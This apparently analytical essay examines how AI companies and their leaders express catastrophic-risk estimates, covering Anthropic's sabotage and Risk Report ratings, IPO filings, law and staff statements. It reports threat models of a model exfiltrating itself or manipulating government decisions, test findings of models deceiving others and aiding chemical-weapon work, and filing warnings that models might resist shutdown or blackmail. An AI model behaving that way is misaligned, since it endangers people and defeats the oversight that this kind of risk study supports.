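| Sabotage | A model with access to a powerful organisation's systems tampers with them, or with its decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power, or AI with dangerous goals causes the harm itself | Very low |
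| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Individuals or small groups use AI to get weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Better-resourced groups make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's summary doesn't give numbers for these words, so "very low" is as hard to interpret here as when Altman used it about extinction. The company also concludes that its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Someone at Anthropic presumably has a rough idea of how high the risks would have to be for the work to fail that test, but the summary doesn't say.

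Anthropic says in the report that it prioritises forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by a relative 50% or more, for example from 10% to 15%. The 50% measures how much successful sabotage would increase the risk, and is not an estimate of how likely sabotage or a catastrophe is.

Anthropic judges each risk in two ways. The "marginal" risk is what its systems add to the danger from other developers' systems. This can be tiny even when the overall danger is great, because a second model that can teach people to make a weapon adds little risk if a rival already sells a model that can. The "absolute" risk is what the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Other developers' dangerous systems don't make this measure smaller, but it is hypothetical, and some real developers may be much less careful than Anthropic.

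### The argument for "very low"

Anthropic bases its sabotage rating on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

- Earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them give little reason to expect a model that consistently pursues dangerous goals.
- Tests found no such goals in Opus 4.6, only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.
- Opus 4.6 isn't capable enough to have undermined those tests.
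- It has little ability to reason in ways people can't read, and limited ability to carry out long software tasks.

The company then considers its monitoring and security and works through eight ways sabotage could happen. In one, a model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. In another, a model manipulates decisions inside a major government.

In tests, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards making chemical weapons when operating a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). When testers told Opus 4.6 to pursue one narrow goal single-mindedly, it also seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others. In a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". That rating can be consistent with the test results,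 because occasional misbehaviour in tests falls far short of a persistent plan that ends in catastrophe. But the sabotage report covers only harm that comes largely from the model's own actions, so it leaves out people deliberately using AI to do harm, which was one of Amodei's three routes to catastrophe in 2023.

Much of the argument also depends on the model's limited ability to deceive and to carry out long tasks. A model that was better at both would undermine it, even if its goals were no worse. Anthropic partly acknowledges this in the *Risk Report*, where it calls serious harm "highly plausible" if AI routinely did major technical work with very little human oversight. It adds that the likelihood would then depend on the AI's goals and on how well people monitored it.

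Anthropic has since moved towards that situation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research group Apollo Research, collects the company's own figures. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Automated monitoring is still oversight, so Anthropic may not have reached the situation it described. But its use of AI changed enough between February and August that a rating based on the February use needs a new justification.

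METR, which had access to some unpublished material, examined Anthropic's February rating of the risk from automated research as "very low". Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported that rating. The risk could still be very low, but readers who accept the rating are partly relying on Anthropic's judgement.

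### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has used similar wording since October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed as of that summer. The table tracks Anthropic's ratings of the risk from misaligned behaviour. A system card is the technical document Anthropic publishes with a new model.

| Date | Document | Rating |
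|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | First Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| June 2026 | System card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| July 2026 | System card for Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Second Risk Report | Low |

The card's summary briefly gave the June rating as "low", while the main text gave it as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on 25 June.

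Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) bases Opus 5's alignment risk rating on a comparison with Fable 5, whose risk the company had rated very low. It says Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new worrying tendencies. If the Fable 5 rating is wrong, the Opus 5 rating probably is too. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, quotes the fuller wording in the table, which puts the risk above that of models released before Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. The risk had therefore grown while staying in the "very low" category, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

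Three weeks after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic raised its rating to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the second Risk Report came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. The Risk Report includes an unreleased internal system called Model 2. The two documents may differ because the company's systems together can pose more risk than any one of them. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic analysed misalignment more formally than automated research or weapons.

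The August report also exposed a flaw in February's rating for known types of weapon. That rating had relied partly on classifiers, programs meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these didn't run on 133 million chats by Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic didn't know about the gap when it called the risk "very low but not negligible". It has since raised the rating, though not above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings. The lapse shows that even a carefully reasoned rating can depend on a safeguard that isn't working, though it doesn't mean that anyone came close to building a weapon.

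The same post says the rating for automated research stayed at "low". But February's rating was "very low", so if the August rating is "low", this risk has also risen. Anthropic is apparently less confident about it because its best tests have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. In August the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues report that the company later announced it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

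### OpenAI and other developers

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's main risk document, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model's capability as "High" if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it could create an unprecedented new route to such harm. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework requires adequate safeguards before a High model is released, and also during development for a Critical model.

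The High and Critical levels indicate how much could go wrong if a model's safeguards failed. They can't be converted into odds of catastrophe without an estimate of how likely the safeguards are to fail. A Critical model that only a few trusted people can use may be less likely to cause a disaster than a High model that millions use with weak safeguards.

OpenAI has issued broader warnings in its own name. In November 2025 it said it treats the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic", and that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, quotes this in a comparison of what companies and their leaders say. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI has since warned that humans could lose "practical control over AI development" if developers are careless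 with AI that builds its own successors.

In the institute's comparison, which runs to November 2025, companies often say less about extreme risks than their leaders do. Google DeepMind revised its safety framework twice in 2025 to cover more extreme risks, including "rogue AI". But its corporate communications rarely mention such risks, while Hassabis regularly discusses them in interviews. Meta is an exception, since the company says as little about these risks as Zuckerberg does. The Chinese developer Z.ai doesn't mention extreme risks in its corporate communications, although its chief executive signed a call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

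The difference is greatest at xAI. According to the institute, the company shares nothing publicly about extreme risks, whereas Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. At a summit in Saudi Arabia in 2024, he gave a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad", which is better evidence of his view than Cruz's secondhand account. His range is the only numerical probability of disaster in the comparison.

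### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement listing the risks to investors. Anthropic filed its statement publicly on 26 October 2026. In it, the company says its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its models might "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic adds that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about such risks, IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports.

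None of these accounts gives a probability, and "could" can mean anything from 25% to one in a million. Companies also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because leaving one out may lead shareholders to sue. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common. Still, Anthropic's list is unusually long, taking up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

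The filing also covers harm to Anthropic's business. Mint quotes the company's warning that a serious incident involving any developer's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. For an investor, a rival's accident that kills a hundred people and leads to strict new laws might matter more than a slightly higher chance of extinction.

Investors still bought Anthropic's shares, which sold at $83, above the company's price range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The high price doesn't show that buyers thought extinction unlikely. Shares and cash would both be worthless if everyone died, so that outcome gives investors no financial reason to prefer cash.

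OpenAI has published no equivalent list. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that the company submitted its draft IPO filing confidentially. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that OpenAI would go public when the time was right. Ryan expects that to happen in 2027 (*OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

### What the law asks for

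California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to give a probability. Its threshold for catastrophe is much lower than any in the Risk Report. A single incident counts if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, and happens in one of several specified ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. This threshold is closer to LEAP's smaller harm event, which also starts at about 50 deaths, than to extinction.

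Anthropic says in the Risk Report that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents. The same phrase can therefore refer to two very different events, so readers comparing the documents need to check which definition applies.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", a category that includes loss of control and help with biological weapons. They can give the estimate in numbers or in words, so a rating like Anthropic's "low" would be an acceptable format.

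### A low rating and a grave warning

On 12 September 2026, four weeks after Anthropic rated its misalignment risk "low", Amodei published his call for a slowdown. He wrote that an extra year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong (quoted in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). He was worried about models that nobody had built yet, while the rating covered models that Anthropic had by mid-July.

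Anthropic had drawn this distinction before. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, it clarified that some passages referred to failures like those it had found in that model, "not all future alignment risks".

A small risk today can belong to a large risk over several years. Suppose the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is 0.1% in the next six months and doubles every six months after that, as models become more powerful. The chance in the eighth period is 12.8%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over the four years is

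$$1 - (0.999 \times 0.998 \times 0.996 \times \dots \times 0.872) \approx 23\%$$

These numbers are invented, but someone who believed them could honestly call the present risk "very low" and also give a figure close to Amodei's 25%.

The definition of sabotage separates the two judgements further, because the harm it does is to make a later catastrophe more likely. Suppose the chance of an eventual catastrophe is 20%, and there is a 1% chance that current models commit sabotage that raises it by half, to 30%. On average, the sabotage adds

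$$1\% \times (30\% - 20\%) = 0.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

Anthropic could reasonably call that contribution very low, although the person making the estimate expects a one-in-five chance of catastrophe from other causes, including less careful developers and people who misuse AI.

Evan Hubinger, who puts the probability of extinction within ten years above 10%, was one of two internal reviewers of the 2025 pilot report and its "very low" rating.

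Either judgement could be wrong even if it is sincere. Each new Anthropic model may also push rivals to move faster and so bring the dangerous models closer. Anthropic discusses this acceleration in the February report, but not as one of the four threats it rates. A model could therefore have a "very low" rating even if its release made the future that Amodei fears more likely. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in ratings that let it keep releasing models, which is a good reason to want more outside reviews like METR's.

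The distinction between present and future models will also matter less if Amodei's timing is right. Mint reports that he warned in September that AI could, within six to twelve months, lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet. If Anthropic keeps to its schedule, it will publish at least two more Risk Reports by September 2027. If AI has that ability by then and Anthropic still rates its own risk "low", the company will need to show that its safeguards can contain such a system, because it could no longer argue that its models are too weak.

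## Whether a leader's remark can count as the company's risk estimate

An answer given on stage usually lacks several things that an estimate needs before a company can stand behind it. Many people will still hear Amodei's 25% as Anthropic's figure because he runs the company. Anthropic's documents give no such percentage, so his remark can look like the best available guide to what the company thinks about the larger danger.

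### What a developer risk estimate needs

A developer risk estimate is a judgement of risk that a company issues as its own, about a stated harm, with a stated scope and method. General guidance on AI risk mostly deals with much more ordinary products than superintelligence, but it gives a fair idea of what such an estimate should contain.

The IEAI (2022), an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes risk assessment as estimating how likely a risk is, analysing the nature and size of its impact, and judging its significance against some standard. It adds that the European Union's proposed AI Act called for assessment before, during and after a technology's introduction. Under CEN's *AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard, providers of AI systems identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. Lawyers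 call the risk that remains after a company has applied its controls "residual risk", and *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* examines how European law treats it.

Together with points from earlier sections, this guidance suggests six requirements:

- **A defined harm.** Nobody can analyse the size of an impact without saying what the impact is.
- **A time span.** This one comes from arithmetic rather than the guidance, since a probability grows with the period it covers.
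- **Stated assumptions about safeguards.** The risk with working controls may be far smaller than the risk without them.
- **A method others can examine.** California's SB 53 already makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risk.
- **Issue in the company's name.** CEN wrote its draft for providers of AI systems, not for their chief executives as private persons.
- **A duty to update.** Monitoring is of little use if the estimate stays the same whatever the company finds.

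The European code of practice allows the estimate to be expressed in words rather than as a percentage. The table applies the six requirements to the leaders' best-known remarks and to one of Anthropic's system cards.

| Statement | Defined harm | Time span | Safeguards | Method | Company's name | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2025: 25% | No | No | No | No | No | No |
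| Amodei, September 2026: "very low", or possibly above 10% | Partly: the question was about all humans dying, the answer about "something going wrong" | No | Partly: right or wrong path | No | No | No |
| Musk: 10–20% | Partly: AI "goes bad", or destroys humanity in Cruz's account | No | No | No | No | No |
| Altman, July 2026: "very low" | Yes: AI wiping out humanity | No | No | No | No | No |
| Altman, September 2026: 10% would be unacceptable | Yes: everyone killed | Yes: end of the decade | No | No | Partly: he spoke about risks OpenAI has taken | No |
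| Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, July 2026: "very low" | Partly: harm from misaligned behaviour, with no death toll | No, but it concerns a present model | Partly: Anthropic describes them in its Risk Reports | Yes: a comparison with Fable 5 | Yes | Partly: Anthropic plans regular Risk Reports |

Altman's September remark scores best of the leaders' remarks, but it contains no estimate. The system card comes closest to a developer's risk estimate, though it covers a much narrower risk than people mean when they ask about p(doom).

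### Why a remark might count anyway

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are," according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. This may be because senior employees see more of the inside information that company heads see, and it raises their estimates of the risk. Senior employees may also have tended to join early, when hardly anyone except the worried took the subject seriously.

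Leaders also decide how much risk their companies take. If Amodei believes his 25% estimate and approves the next training run anyway, one could argue that Anthropic is in practice acting on that estimate, whatever its documents contain. Investors treat a chief executive's remark about next year's sales as a company forecast, and it would be odd to take the same person's remark about catastrophe less seriously.

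Comparing a leader's risk estimate to a sales forecast is of limited help, because a sales forecast draws on audited accounts and investors can check it against actual sales a year later. The decision to build a model also doesn't depend mainly on the total risk. Someone who thinks that rivals will build dangerous AI regardless could put the total at 25%, believe that Anthropic's work lowers it from 27%, and think it right to continue. The figure that matters for the decision is then the two-point reduction, which Amodei has never stated.

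A remark may also deserve weight because it harms the speaker's own interests. Telling people that your technology could kill them ought to put off customers and attract regulators. In *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), Amodei denies that he is responsible for the public's mood about AI, so evidently some people think his warnings have harmed the industry. The size of that harm is unclear, since Axios notes that Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres before extinction became a mainstream topic.

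### Gut feelings with a decimal point

Hinton told CNN that people who put odds on an AI catastrophe are "just giving you their gut feeling", Axios reports. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that stating a probability implies expertise. To a journalist, "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction from AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, likewise thinks the number lends authority to an otherwise wild claim.

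Gold's point about the missing record is right, but it applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38%, Altman's "very low" and Amodei's 25%, so it isn't a reason to ignore one of them rather than another. A developer risk estimate would have the same problem, since the company would still have to guess some of its inputs.

When a method is written down, other people can find mistakes in it. METR could criticise Anthropic's rating for automated research because the company had written down its argument. The 25% has no written argument, so nobody could review it in the same way.

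The event being estimated also changes from one remark to the next. In February 2026 Amodei told the New York Times, "I think something will go wrong with someone's AI system", according to Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives*. Seven months later he told CNN that the chance of "something going wrong" is very low on the right path. He presumably meant an accident in February and a catastrophe in September, but he used nearly the same words for both.

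Journalists then add details that the leader left out. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* explains that by "really, really badly" Amodei means outcomes such as threats to whole societies, badly misused AI and existential risks, but the reporter supplied that list. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese digest of his June interview, can be read as applying the 10–25% to *present* AI. As a company estimate, that would contradict the "very low" rating that Anthropic gave its newest models the same month.

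Even a written post that gives a date can be misreported. Scripps News printed Evan Hubinger's "above 10%" as under 10%, and Shendruk, while criticising the figure, changed Hubinger's ten-year deadline to 2030. Careless reporting affects companies too, but when a company has published a document, readers can check the reports against it.

Finally, a company's risk estimate should not change just because it has a new chief executive. Suppose Amodei retired and his successor thought the risk was 2%. If the chief executive's opinion were the company's estimate, Anthropic's estimate would fall from 25% to 2% without any new test results.

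### The charge that doom talk is marketing

Some critics think the leaders don't believe their own warnings. This charge was already common in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement while racing to build the technology. One version is that the warnings advertise the product by making it seem very powerful. Another is that they draw governments' attention away from present harms to remote dangers, or encourage rules that favour the leading companies. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, calls the signatures paradoxical and writes that believers in superintelligence see it as both a Holy Grail and a "cool doomsday scenario".

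The charge came up again in September 2026. According to Axios, Hubinger's post came shortly before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". The sale later went very well, but that doesn't support either view, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the post.

The usual reply is that if fear sold technology, more technology companies would use it. Most of their leaders play down the danger instead. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether the fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, compared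 the technology to a microwave oven. By the summer of 2025, he and Amodei were publicly criticizing each other, in a dispute that Fortune (2025) described as a split between an Nvidia camp and an Anthropic camp.

This reply shows that warning of catastrophe isn't good business for every company, but Anthropic could still benefit from it. Nvidia profits from every developer's growth and would lose from any slowdown, whereas Anthropic sells itself partly on being the careful developer, which is worth more in a dangerous industry.

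Altman's record doesn't settle the matter either. In a February 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and well funded, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." A cynic would say he used the warning to attract money and staff, then dropped it when it became a nuisance. A more charitable reader would say he meant it in 2015, when there was little to sell, and commercial pressure has since made him more guarded. He may also have changed his mind.

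How much a possible marketing motive should reduce our trust depends on how often unworried leaders would give grim figures. Suppose half of all company heads privately put the risk at 10% or more. Suppose 30% of these worried leaders say so in public, and 10% of the others say the same thing because it helps the company. The chance that a leader who gives a grim figure believes it is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 75\%$$

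If unworried leaders made the remark as often as worried ones, 30% of the time, the chance that the speaker is worried would stay at 50%. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Even a completely sincere remark would show only what the leader believes, not whether the belief is accurate.

### Coxon's claim about private fears

Jacob Coxon suspects instead that AI leaders understate their fears in public. He is a mathematician who spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. When he resigned on 8 September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible"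 but express fear in private. NDTV's *AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End* reproduces most of his thread, in which he also suggests a temporary ban on making models more capable.

If he is right, the public estimates are too low as a guide to what leaders believe, and silence is only weak evidence that a leader isn't worried. With the invented numbers above, 70% of the worried leaders and 90% of the unworried ones say nothing grim. A leader who says nothing grim is still 44% likely to be worried, down only slightly from the 50% we started with. This weakens the earlier suggestion that the five leaders without a percentage are probably less worried than Amodei and Musk.

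Coxon names no executive and gives no private figure, so nobody can compare what any leader said in public and in private. He was also a fairly junior researcher, and it isn't clear how often he heard executives talk about their fears. He has been more specific about his colleagues, saying in International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* that he heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" inside Anthropic, and that colleagues there see the next year or two as deciding humanity's fate.

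People with more to lose have given this some support. Marks's remark about senior employees is consistent with it, and Amodei told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, apparently meaning that it had played them down. Nolan also reports that executives at both companies have tried to claim that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, which is the kind of reassurance Coxon complains about.

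However, some of the most alarming statements on record are public ones by executives. An executive who says 25% at a conference is not making much effort to sound sensible. Coxon's claim may fit Altman or the heads of the larger companies better than it fits Amodei, but this is a guess, because there are no private statements to compare.

### What the staff say

Employees can serve as a rough check on their leaders, since many of them see the same systems and don't have to speak for the company. Several gave their views within weeks of Coxon's resignation:

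| Speaker | Position | Statement | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science lead, Anthropic | Extinction above 10% within a decade | Reply to Coxon on X |
| Neel Nanda | Researcher, Google DeepMind | Extinction at least 10% | Palisade interview |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction about 50% | Palisade interview |
| Paul Christiano | New member of OpenAI's board | Expects permanent loss of control if developers build superintelligence without better alignment | Statement on joining the board |
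| Jason Wolfe | Technical staff, OpenAI | Doesn't know his probability of literal extinction | Reply to Hubinger on X |

Smartmania reports that Nanda called his own figure absurdly high and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Irving compared the odds to a coin toss. Christiano, who in 2023 put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, wrote that most people could die if humanity lost control. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

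These statements make it less likely that Amodei made up his 25% for an audience. People who know the field well hold similar or more pessimistic views, and Irving's figure for extinction alone is twice Amodei's for things going really badly. But the speakers either selected themselves or were chosen because they had something to say. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and had published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. The people who answered Coxon on X mostly wanted to agree with him, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) then gathered nine who were warning of the danger. An engineer who puts the risk at 0.1% had little reason to join in and would have found it unpleasant to do so.

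In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of several companies, the largest group of staff to speak up, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but they gave no probabilities. The figures that individual employees have given are not independent of one another or of the leaders' views, since these people read the same arguments, work in the same buildings and sometimes hire each other.

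The motives of staff are also open to question. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that the fear isn't "galaxy brained marketing". He may well mean it, but he gave up nothing by saying so, and Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do it once the share sale made them rich. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers of her Palisade interview to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

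None of these statements is a company position. Marks and another Anthropic employee, Anna Wang, said they were writing in a personal capacity. Hubinger's post is more ambiguous, because he first wrote that "*we* really do earnestly believe" AI could kill all humans, then gave the 10% as his personal view. A journalist could easily take that "we" to mean Anthropic.

Anthropic's response was revealing. Soon after his first post, Hubinger added that he thinks the risk from present models is low and that he worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. When CNN asked the company for comment, Anthropic pointed to this second post. The company thus directed attention to the part that matches its own Risk Report and neither adopted nor disowned the 10%. (Coxon agrees about present models. He told CNN that they pose no risk of extinction.)

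### Does a single number hide choice?

Amodei no longer gives a percentage. The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes him as telling CNN that he would rather "decompose those probabilities" by path and focus on "our agency", meaning our ability to choose the right path.

He is right that a single number combines the danger of each path with the chance of taking it. A bare percentage can also make listeners passive, as if they could not affect the outcome.

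People can assign a probability to an outcome and still be able to affect it. A politician who thinks she has a 40% chance of winning an election can keep campaigning, and the estimate may help her decide where to campaign. Decomposing a probability means giving a separate number for each path to the outcome, which Amodei did not do.

He had the material for something better, because he has described the paths in some detail. His plan of September 2026 has three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an agreed pace among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with the rest of the world. His warning about going too slowly adds another path. A company could turn this into conditional estimates like the following, where all the percentages are invented:

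| Situation at the end of 2028 | Chance that humanity permanently loses control of AI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| Leading developers in democracies have outside evaluators and keep to an agreed pace | 3% |
| They have outside evaluators but no agreed pace | 12% |
| They slow down alone, and less careful developers overtake them | 20% |

A table like this has a defined harm, a date, and conditions that an outsider could check at the end of 2028. The differences between its rows show how much each choice would change the risk. With these numbers, an agreement on pace would lower the risk by nine percentage points, and slowing down alone would be worse than racing. If the last two figures were swapped, slowing down alone would be better. Amodei's advice to slow down, but not too much, depends on how these risks compare, and he has never said how large he thinks they are.

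Amodei also would not have to predict his own behaviour to fill in the second column. He would face that problem only when estimating the probability that the world takes each path, and even there it is smaller than he suggests. The first step of his plan is Anthropic's own choice, and the company has committed to it. The other two depend on rivals and governments, whose actions he can forecast as he would anything else. In the same interview he said that these steps would be harder and that "we may not succeed", which is already a vague forecast.

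LEAP's experts and the Delphi panel have shown that people can make conditional estimates. Christiano made one in words when he joined OpenAI's board. He said he expected people to lose control of superintelligence if it were built without better alignment, which, taken literally, means a conditional probability above 50%.

Amodei has a practical reason to hold back. Newspapers that reported his "really, really badly" as extinction would probably quote the highest figure in the table without its condition. A written company estimate would protect him better than an interview, though the headline might be just as bad.

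He has also been specific about harm. In a passage of his January 2026 essay that Axios quotes, he described a "serious risk" of a major biological attack over a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions. The passage gives an event, a rough size and a rough period, and lacks only a probability and an account of how he reached it.

### What a remark is still good for

A leader's remark may be useful even when it can't count as the company's estimate. It is one answer from an unusually well-informed person, so readers can consider it alongside survey answers, as long as they give it no more weight than a single respondent with a financial stake. If a leader answered the same well-defined question every year, a change in the answer could be an early sign of something the company had seen but not yet published. Amodei's range can't be used this way because his wording has varied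 more than his numbers.

Leaders' remarks can also record how much risk they consider unacceptable. If OpenAI's own analysts ever estimated a 6% chance that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade, its board could remind Altman that he had called even that much risk too high.

A leader's remark is most useful as a reason to ask for the analysis behind it. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that there is a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. An aviation regulator would ask to see the analysis rather than simply record the 10% figure, and if there was none, it would ask why the company was building the aircraft.

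Regulators, shareholders and company boards could ask Anthropic whether the company shares chief executive Dario Amodei's view, which event his 25% refers to, and how the figure would change if Anthropic stopped building frontier models. The last question matters because Amodei reportedly believes the company lowers the risk more than it raises it, and he can't know that without at least roughly comparing the risk with and without Anthropic building those models.

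Outside evaluators will soon be in a good position to check the answers. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that Anthropic has promised them permanent access like that of employees, and that Altman wrote that OpenAI "will do the same". The plan is for evaluators to verify safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. The companies could add the risk estimate to those tasks, even if the first estimate was a range as wide as 1% to 40%.
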